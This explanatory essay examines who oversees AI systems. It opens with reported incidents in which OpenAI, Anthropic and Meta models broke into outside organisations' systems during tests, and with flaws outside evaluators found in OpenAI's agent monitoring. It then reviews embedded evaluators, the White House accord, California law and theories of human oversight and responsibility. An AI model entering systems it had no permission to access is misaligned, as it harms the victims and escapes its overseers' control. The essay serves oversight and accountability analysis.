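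The on-call staff in June seem to have had the authority to stop the evaluation, but they judged that they didn't need to. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June the staff needed a reason to stop. The new rule will be hard to keep if false alerts are common.

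OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It reached this conclusion by running the monitors on records of the incident, but it had first improved them with hindsight, so they may do less well on a problem nobody has seen before.

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Even a strict duty to inform victims depends on someone watching the tests, and it would not have helped at that stage because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

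OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fell outside those dates, so the public account of how staff handled them comes mainly from OpenAI. A court may find out more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face case was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety.

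Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. ITPro reports that the wider run of incidents affected an Australian government website.

Responsibility is harder to trace when a contractor runs the evaluation. The contractor may configure the test environment and see the logs, while the developer knows what the model can do and has the authority to withdraw it. If their contract does not say who stops a test, each may wait for the other. They may also be slow to tell the victim. A contractor might mention an odd log entry in its weekly report, and the developer might then spend another week checking whether it is serious. Those two weeks matter to a public agency that holds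 health records, because it has to find out whose records are affected and may have to warn those people. A contract could avoid much of this by naming one person on each side and setting a deadline in hours for contacting the owner of an affected system.

### Who can stop training or a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have written procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The companies agree on the general approach but give the final decision to different people.

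Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews tests for dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board-level Safety and Security Committee could halt a release.

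At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, to approve the safety argument before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability.

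These procedures were mainly for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The GPT-4o update was a different kind of problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had reviewed ordinary behaviour less formally. The procedures also concentrate on release, while the July incident happened in internal tests, mostly with a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers have had the same blind spot, because they usually received a finished model shortly before launch. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally, and may depend on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from wider access, but the July incident supports its argument.

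The companies can stop training when they choose to. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI said this was expensive and delayed its research. OpenAI itself decided to pause and, later, to resume.

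### Outside evaluators with inside access

Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

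A second trial took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The researchers had no right to reveal what it removed. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

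On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, an AI research organisation, had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers METR and three other AI research organisations, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

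The terms differ a good deal. The table compares METR's terms, from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in press reports on Apollo's work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
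| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must hear of substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |

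Anthropic has three tiers of access for its evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI's other assessors have more specific tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI runs for behaviour such as deception. METR is to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's monitoring, focusing on its largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes Goodfire partly a builder. Its work may well make the models safer, but it generally could not have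 validated them under the banks' old guidance.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's work is narrower in scope than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are credible and the projects valuable, but that they fall short of what Altman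 promised.

The access is still much greater than it was in the summer. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people would have about 500 working days in four months if they all worked full time. They could read far more themselves and follow up on answers that don't make sense.

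According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, and their regulator can impose penalties. Anthropic chose METR, whose published rights cover access and publication. If METR thought a training run was dangerous, it could say so, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop it.

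Assessors with the right to publish may also have to wait to use it. In September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessments. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of them gives a company time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since it would mainly protect the managers.

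### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers more companies but in less detail. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agrees to four layers of control:

1. Technical controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, and keep them out of systems they have no permission to enter.
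2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from both and ensures that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could matter most. If an auditor reports directly to board members, executives under pressure to launch a model cannot set aside the auditor's findings without the board knowing. British nuclear licensees give the head of the design authority access to the board for a similar reason.

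However, the accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree with it on what to test. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text acknowledges lawmakers may later make the steps compulsory.

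The first deadlines were set on 3 December, when officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January.

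It is not clear whether the embedded evaluators count as auditors. The accord allows either evaluators or auditors, and OpenAI has presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments. But the third layer is supposed to check whether a company's controls work as a whole. Transluce's six weeks on one set of tests would not cover that, though METR's work on monitoring comes closer.

### Promises and legal duties

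Most of these commitments bind a company only as long as it wants to keep them.

| Commitment | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: bad behaviour can block a launch | Company promise | Announced in May 2025 |
| OpenAI: clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run | Company promise | Announced in August 2026 as work under way |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | Company promise and an arrangement with METR | METR at work since October; others have less access |
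| OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators | Company promise | Four agreements signed, with narrower access |
| Accord: internal team and outside auditor | Voluntary | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards and board committee meeting | Voluntary | Due by 31 January 2027; the meeting is only an aim |

Some duties have the force of law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can rewrite its framework but must publish the new version and give its reasons. The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, since developers must send summaries to the state of how they assess the catastrophic risks of such use.

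Developers must report the most serious safety incidents to the state, though not to the victim, within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition of these incidents mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in at another company might not qualify.

The Act also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. If they have good reason to believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger, they can tell the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. An on-call engineer who is overruled about stopping a run could report that decision, as long as the danger is that severe.

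## Who should hold the authority to oversee

An engineer who can report a dangerous training run but cannot stop it has only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks. These conditions can also be used to compare the people who might do the job.

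### What an overseer needs

- *Causal power:* she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does a right to object if nobody acts on objections.
- *Epistemic access:* she knows enough to see that a risk is close and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control:* she can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that her mind wanders, may not be able to.
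- *Fitting intentions:* she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This also limits whom a hospital can fairly blame. If the nurse could not have known that the sepsis alarm had stopped receiving lactate results, she was not responsible for the patient it missed, whatever her job description says.

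Intentions are hard to regulate. Sterz and colleagues find little about intentions in the AI Act, which deals with what people do rather than why. Making overseers answer for their decisions might encourage them to take care, but someone who has to file a report every time she overrules the system may let a doubtful output through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, though it won't stop a person who means harm.

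The four conditions come from philosophical argument and a reading of earlier research, not from an experiment. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the system.

### Five candidates

The table judges five possible overseers by these conditions. The entries are judgements about the usual case.

| Candidate | Power | Knowledge | Self-control | Intentions |
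|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Can change the system itself | Know how it works, but seldom see it in use | Good, unless a launch is close | Have a stake in its success |
| Operators with domain expertise | Can usually overrule single outputs | Know the work and the case, but seldom how the system fails | Weak when they are busy or bored | Care about the case, but have targets to meet |
| Dedicated oversight team | Whatever the organisation grants | Can combine domain and system expertise, at some distance from the work | Have time, but also long dull stretches | Good, if their manager has no stake in output |
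| Independent outsiders | Regulators can give orders; evaluators mostly advise or publish | Limited by their access | Good | No stake in a launch, but may need the company's goodwill |
| Other AI systems | Whatever people connect them to | Can read everything, but may have the system's blind spots | Do not get tired | Cannot answer for the result |

Builders can repair a fault for everyone at once. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, OpenAI could restore the old version, which no user could have done. But builders tend to test a system against their own idea of its purpose, so they can miss a mistake in that idea, such as treating medical costs as a measure of medical need.

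Operators often have evidence that the system lacks. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers had heard the calls themselves, and in general, skill at the work seems to help people catch errors. But an operator's authority usually ends with the case in front of her. A nurse who overrules the alarm for one patient does nothing for a patient on another ward. An operator's duties may also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to correct unfair scores and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both jobs well.

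A dedicated team has time to look for patterns, and nobody on it has to treat patients as well. But watching can be dull. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and has so little to do that her attention drifts. The team also works at a distance from the ward, so it may not know that the night shift enters vital signs late.

Outsiders have the least to lose if a system turns out to be bad, which is why banks use independent validators. But outsiders often lack power. For example, the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a training run. Regulators have more power. In a radiology example by Gaube and colleagues, they can withdraw a model's approval or order the company to retrain it. But they work from audits and incident reports, so they may act only after patients have been harmed.

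Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring software as a tool that supports the people in charge, so neither group would count an AI monitor as an overseer. An AI monitor can read far more than any person, and only software could follow thousands of agents at once, but a monitor can't explain itself to a patient's family or lose a professional licence.

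An AI monitor may also miss the same errors as other overseers. Suppose a nurse misses 30% of a model's dangerous replies and an AI monitor also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the dangerous replies get past both. If they miss the same ones, 30% still get through and the monitor adds nothing. A monitor built on the same model as the system it watches is probably closer to the second case. It would be safer to let the monitor pause an action and leave a person to decide whether to resume it, since a pause is usually easy to undo.

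### Three layers of oversight

Since no candidate does well on everything, Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers. *Real-time* overseers correct single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* overseers look at many cases over days or weeks, and can retrain the model or change how people use it. *Compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. In every layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. If they cannot deal with a risk themselves, they can pass a warning to another layer.

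One of their worked examples is a hiring system. Applicants record themselves answering interview questions, and the software transcribes the answers and scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. It learned to do this from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and those errors can lower an applicant's score.

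| Layer | Overseer | Watches | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Accuracy and fairness across groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment | Warn the others, stop the scoring or suggest a remedy |

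The hiring manager would have trouble spotting a bias against a group. Suppose the software wrongly gives low scores to 8% of suitable native speakers and 16% of suitable applicants with another first language. Among 25 suitable applicants in the second group, she would see four wrong scores instead of the two expected at the native speakers' rate, and could put the difference down to chance. Among 2,500, the technician would see 400 instead of 200. But he could not tell from those totals whether a particular applicant deserves an interview, which the manager can judge by watching the video.

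The person at risk can be an overseer too. In another example, a device gives insulin automatically to someone with type 1 diabetes. She can overrule a suggested dose or turn the automation off, because she can feel whether she is shaky or sweating. Clinicians review her data every few months and adjust the settings, and the manufacturer's engineers look for faults that affect many patients.

Real-time oversight may not be possible when many AI agents work together quickly. Gaube and colleagues suggest building limits into these systems before deployment. More of the responsibility then falls on whoever sets the limits.

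Sterz and colleagues define oversight more narrowly. They exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions, so their definition would leave out some of the technician's work. But they say their four conditions could also apply to other roles.

### When two overseers rely on each other

When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in the hiring case, they noticed a risk of "diffusion of responsibility" across two designated overseers, where each might leave a problem to the other. The researchers don't describe how this would happen, but their plan makes it possible because the technician and the compliance officer can each stop the scoring at their own discretion.

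Suppose the technician sees low scores for one group and reports them to the compliance officer, because he thinks fairness is her job. She waits for him to rule out a technical fault. The hiring manager keeps using the scores, knowing that two colleagues are watching the system.

Adding a second overseer can even make oversight worse. Suppose one careful overseer misses 30% of problems. Two who work independently and just as carefully would miss only 9%. But if each relaxes and misses 60%, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The second overseer helps only if each still misses less than about 55%.

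Gaube and colleagues call for clearer roles and ways to hold people accountable. Their template for planning oversight also has a place for escalation paths, which set out who must be told about a problem and who acts next. For the hiring system, a path could require that if the gap between groups stays above five points for two weeks, the technician stops the scoring that day and tells the compliance officer, who alone may restart it.

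An escalation path also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. Even so, a warning can reach the right person and have no effect, as happened at OpenAI before the July break-in.

The researchers tried their template on four kinds of system, including air traffic control. They found it useful for exposing gaps in a plan, but did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

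### Tracing a result to a person

An organisation could fill all three layers and still have nobody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments wanted to keep humans in control but nobody had said exactly what that meant. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person's whole task might be to press a button when a light comes on.

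They propose two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A sepsis alarm that reacts mainly to a doctor's order for antibiotics fails this condition because the hospital wanted a warning before the doctor suspected anything.

The *tracing* condition requires that what a system does can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes a fuller version that requires this person to have "a proper moral understanding". They must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects, so a name in a log is not enough.

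Other researchers often use the two conditions. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found tracing in 17 publications and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

Researchers on automated driving have gone furthest in turning the conditions into measurements. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) explain that a partly automated car meets the tracking condition when it acts in line with the driver's reasons at several levels, from getting home to overtaking to steering. They also mention a quantitative version for controlling vehicles, and one of them, Simeon Calvert, has a framework for applying the conditions in practice.

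*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have. It studies only drivers, although it notes that government, regulators and manufacturers may share control and responsibility. A study of drivers alone can't show whether an engineer knows about a fault that no driver has noticed.

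A rough score for the sepsis alarm shows why it matters to look at everyone. The numbers below and the simple scoring rule are invented for this example, and are not Calvert's. Each person gets a mark from 0 to 10 for understanding how the alarm can fail (U) and another for recognising their own responsibility if it does (R). Because one person must have both, each person's score is the lower of the two.

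| Person | Understanding (U) | Recognised responsibility (R) | Lower mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of emergency medicine | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Data scientist at the software company | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital technician | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Nurse | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The score for the whole system is the best individual score:

T = max over all people *i* of min(U*ᵢ*, R*ᵢ*)

Here T is 3, although the best mark in each column is 9. Someone who looked only at those two marks would miss that the data scientist understands the alarm but thinks that patients are the hospital's business, while the head of emergency medicine accepts responsibility for an alarm she doesn't understand.

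The score also shows which remedies would help. T would rise to 7 if the software company taught the head of emergency medicine how the alarm fails and raised her understanding to 7. It would also rise to 7 if the company made the data scientist a named safety contact and he took the job seriously enough to raise his second mark to 7. Giving the data scientist another course on the model would not raise T, and neither would having the nurse sign a form saying she is accountable.

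This score doesn't measure whether a person has the power to change the system. The head of emergency medicine might understand the alarm perfectly and accept full responsibility, but still be unable to change a model that belongs to another company. Sterz and colleagues' first condition would expose that problem. The marks can also easily be too high, since people who have just sat through a briefing may overrate what they know. It would be better to ask each person what the alarm does when the lactate result is missing.

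### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be responsible for everything a learning machine does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict how it will behave. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers and users may be unable to do either. Blaming them would be unfair, but there would be nobody else to blame, a problem he called the *responsibility gap*.

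One reply is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each case. The data scientists can't predict which patients the alarm will miss, but they know from testing that it will miss some, and the hospital chose to install it anyway. OpenAI may not have expected the Hugging Face break-in, but it chose to run the tests with fewer safeguards than usual. Matthias's argument is stronger when a system does something no reasonable person could have foreseen.

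The size of the gap also depends on the kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal guilt usually depends on knowledge and intention. A patient could therefore receive compensation from a manufacturer even if nobody there deserved punishment.

Another danger is that responsibility falls on someone who had little control. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

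Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

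Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such an inaccurate system. Sterz and colleagues' account also allows several people to be responsible for the same harm, so disciplining the detective need not have excused anyone else.

Operators seem to notice when their authority is not real. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. A hospital that wants its nurses to feel responsible for the alarm may therefore have to let them make real decisions about it.

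### Green's burden of proof

The Detroit case is part of a wider argument against relying on human oversight. Green studied 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Green objects that an agency can get around this by having someone approve every output.
- Fourteen stress that people are free to overrule the algorithm. He cites evidence that they often do so badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on White ones with the same risk score.
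- Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, usually without defining it. The methods they suggest, such as explanations, have a poor record of helping people catch errors.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received. When people criticised it, the service called it merely a second opinion for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the system's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

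Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without his COMPAS scores. Green argues that there is no reason to use the scores unless they are allowed to change a sentence, in which case the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

He would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to:

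1. Show that the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police.
2. Consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
3. Test whether people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it.
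4. Plan how to monitor its use, for example by checking whether staff overrule it more often for one racial group.
5. Publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body.

The second step affects how much the agency has to prove. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

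For the last step, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Throughout, he would assume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does.

### Replies to Green

Sterz and colleagues agree that lawmakers should not rely on oversight without saying what makes it effective, but they think it is too early to dismiss oversight for the same reason. They cite cases in which people caught a machine's errors, including the one in Allegheny County. Green knew of that study but thought most of the evidence pointed the other way.

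The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, which is the real-time layer. His own proposal also depends on people, but they review the system as a whole, as the systemic and compliance layers do. He provides little evidence about how well those people would do. A city council may be no better at assessing an algorithm than a judge is at assessing a risk score, and Green does not present a test of that.

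Part of his argument would hold even if overseers became much better. A perfect overseer could remove every false match from a facial recognition system, but the police could still use it to follow innocent people around a city. Whether they should have that power is a political question, and better checking could make it harder to raise.

A more practical objection is that a small agency may not be able to afford two rounds of experiments, and the results could be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model. During the tests, people also keep making decisions without the algorithm, and those decisions may be worse. Green limits the full process to important decisions and notes that an agency can improve its work in other ways in the meantime. A shorter test with planted errors after each update would cost less than repeating the experiments.

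A hospital could apply the same burden of proof to its sepsis alarm. Before listing "a nurse reviews every alarm" as a safeguard, it would test whether its nurses catch planted faults, such as a missing lactate result. If they caught few, it would need a different safeguard, such as an automatic warning when the result is missing and a technician with authority to switch the alarm off.
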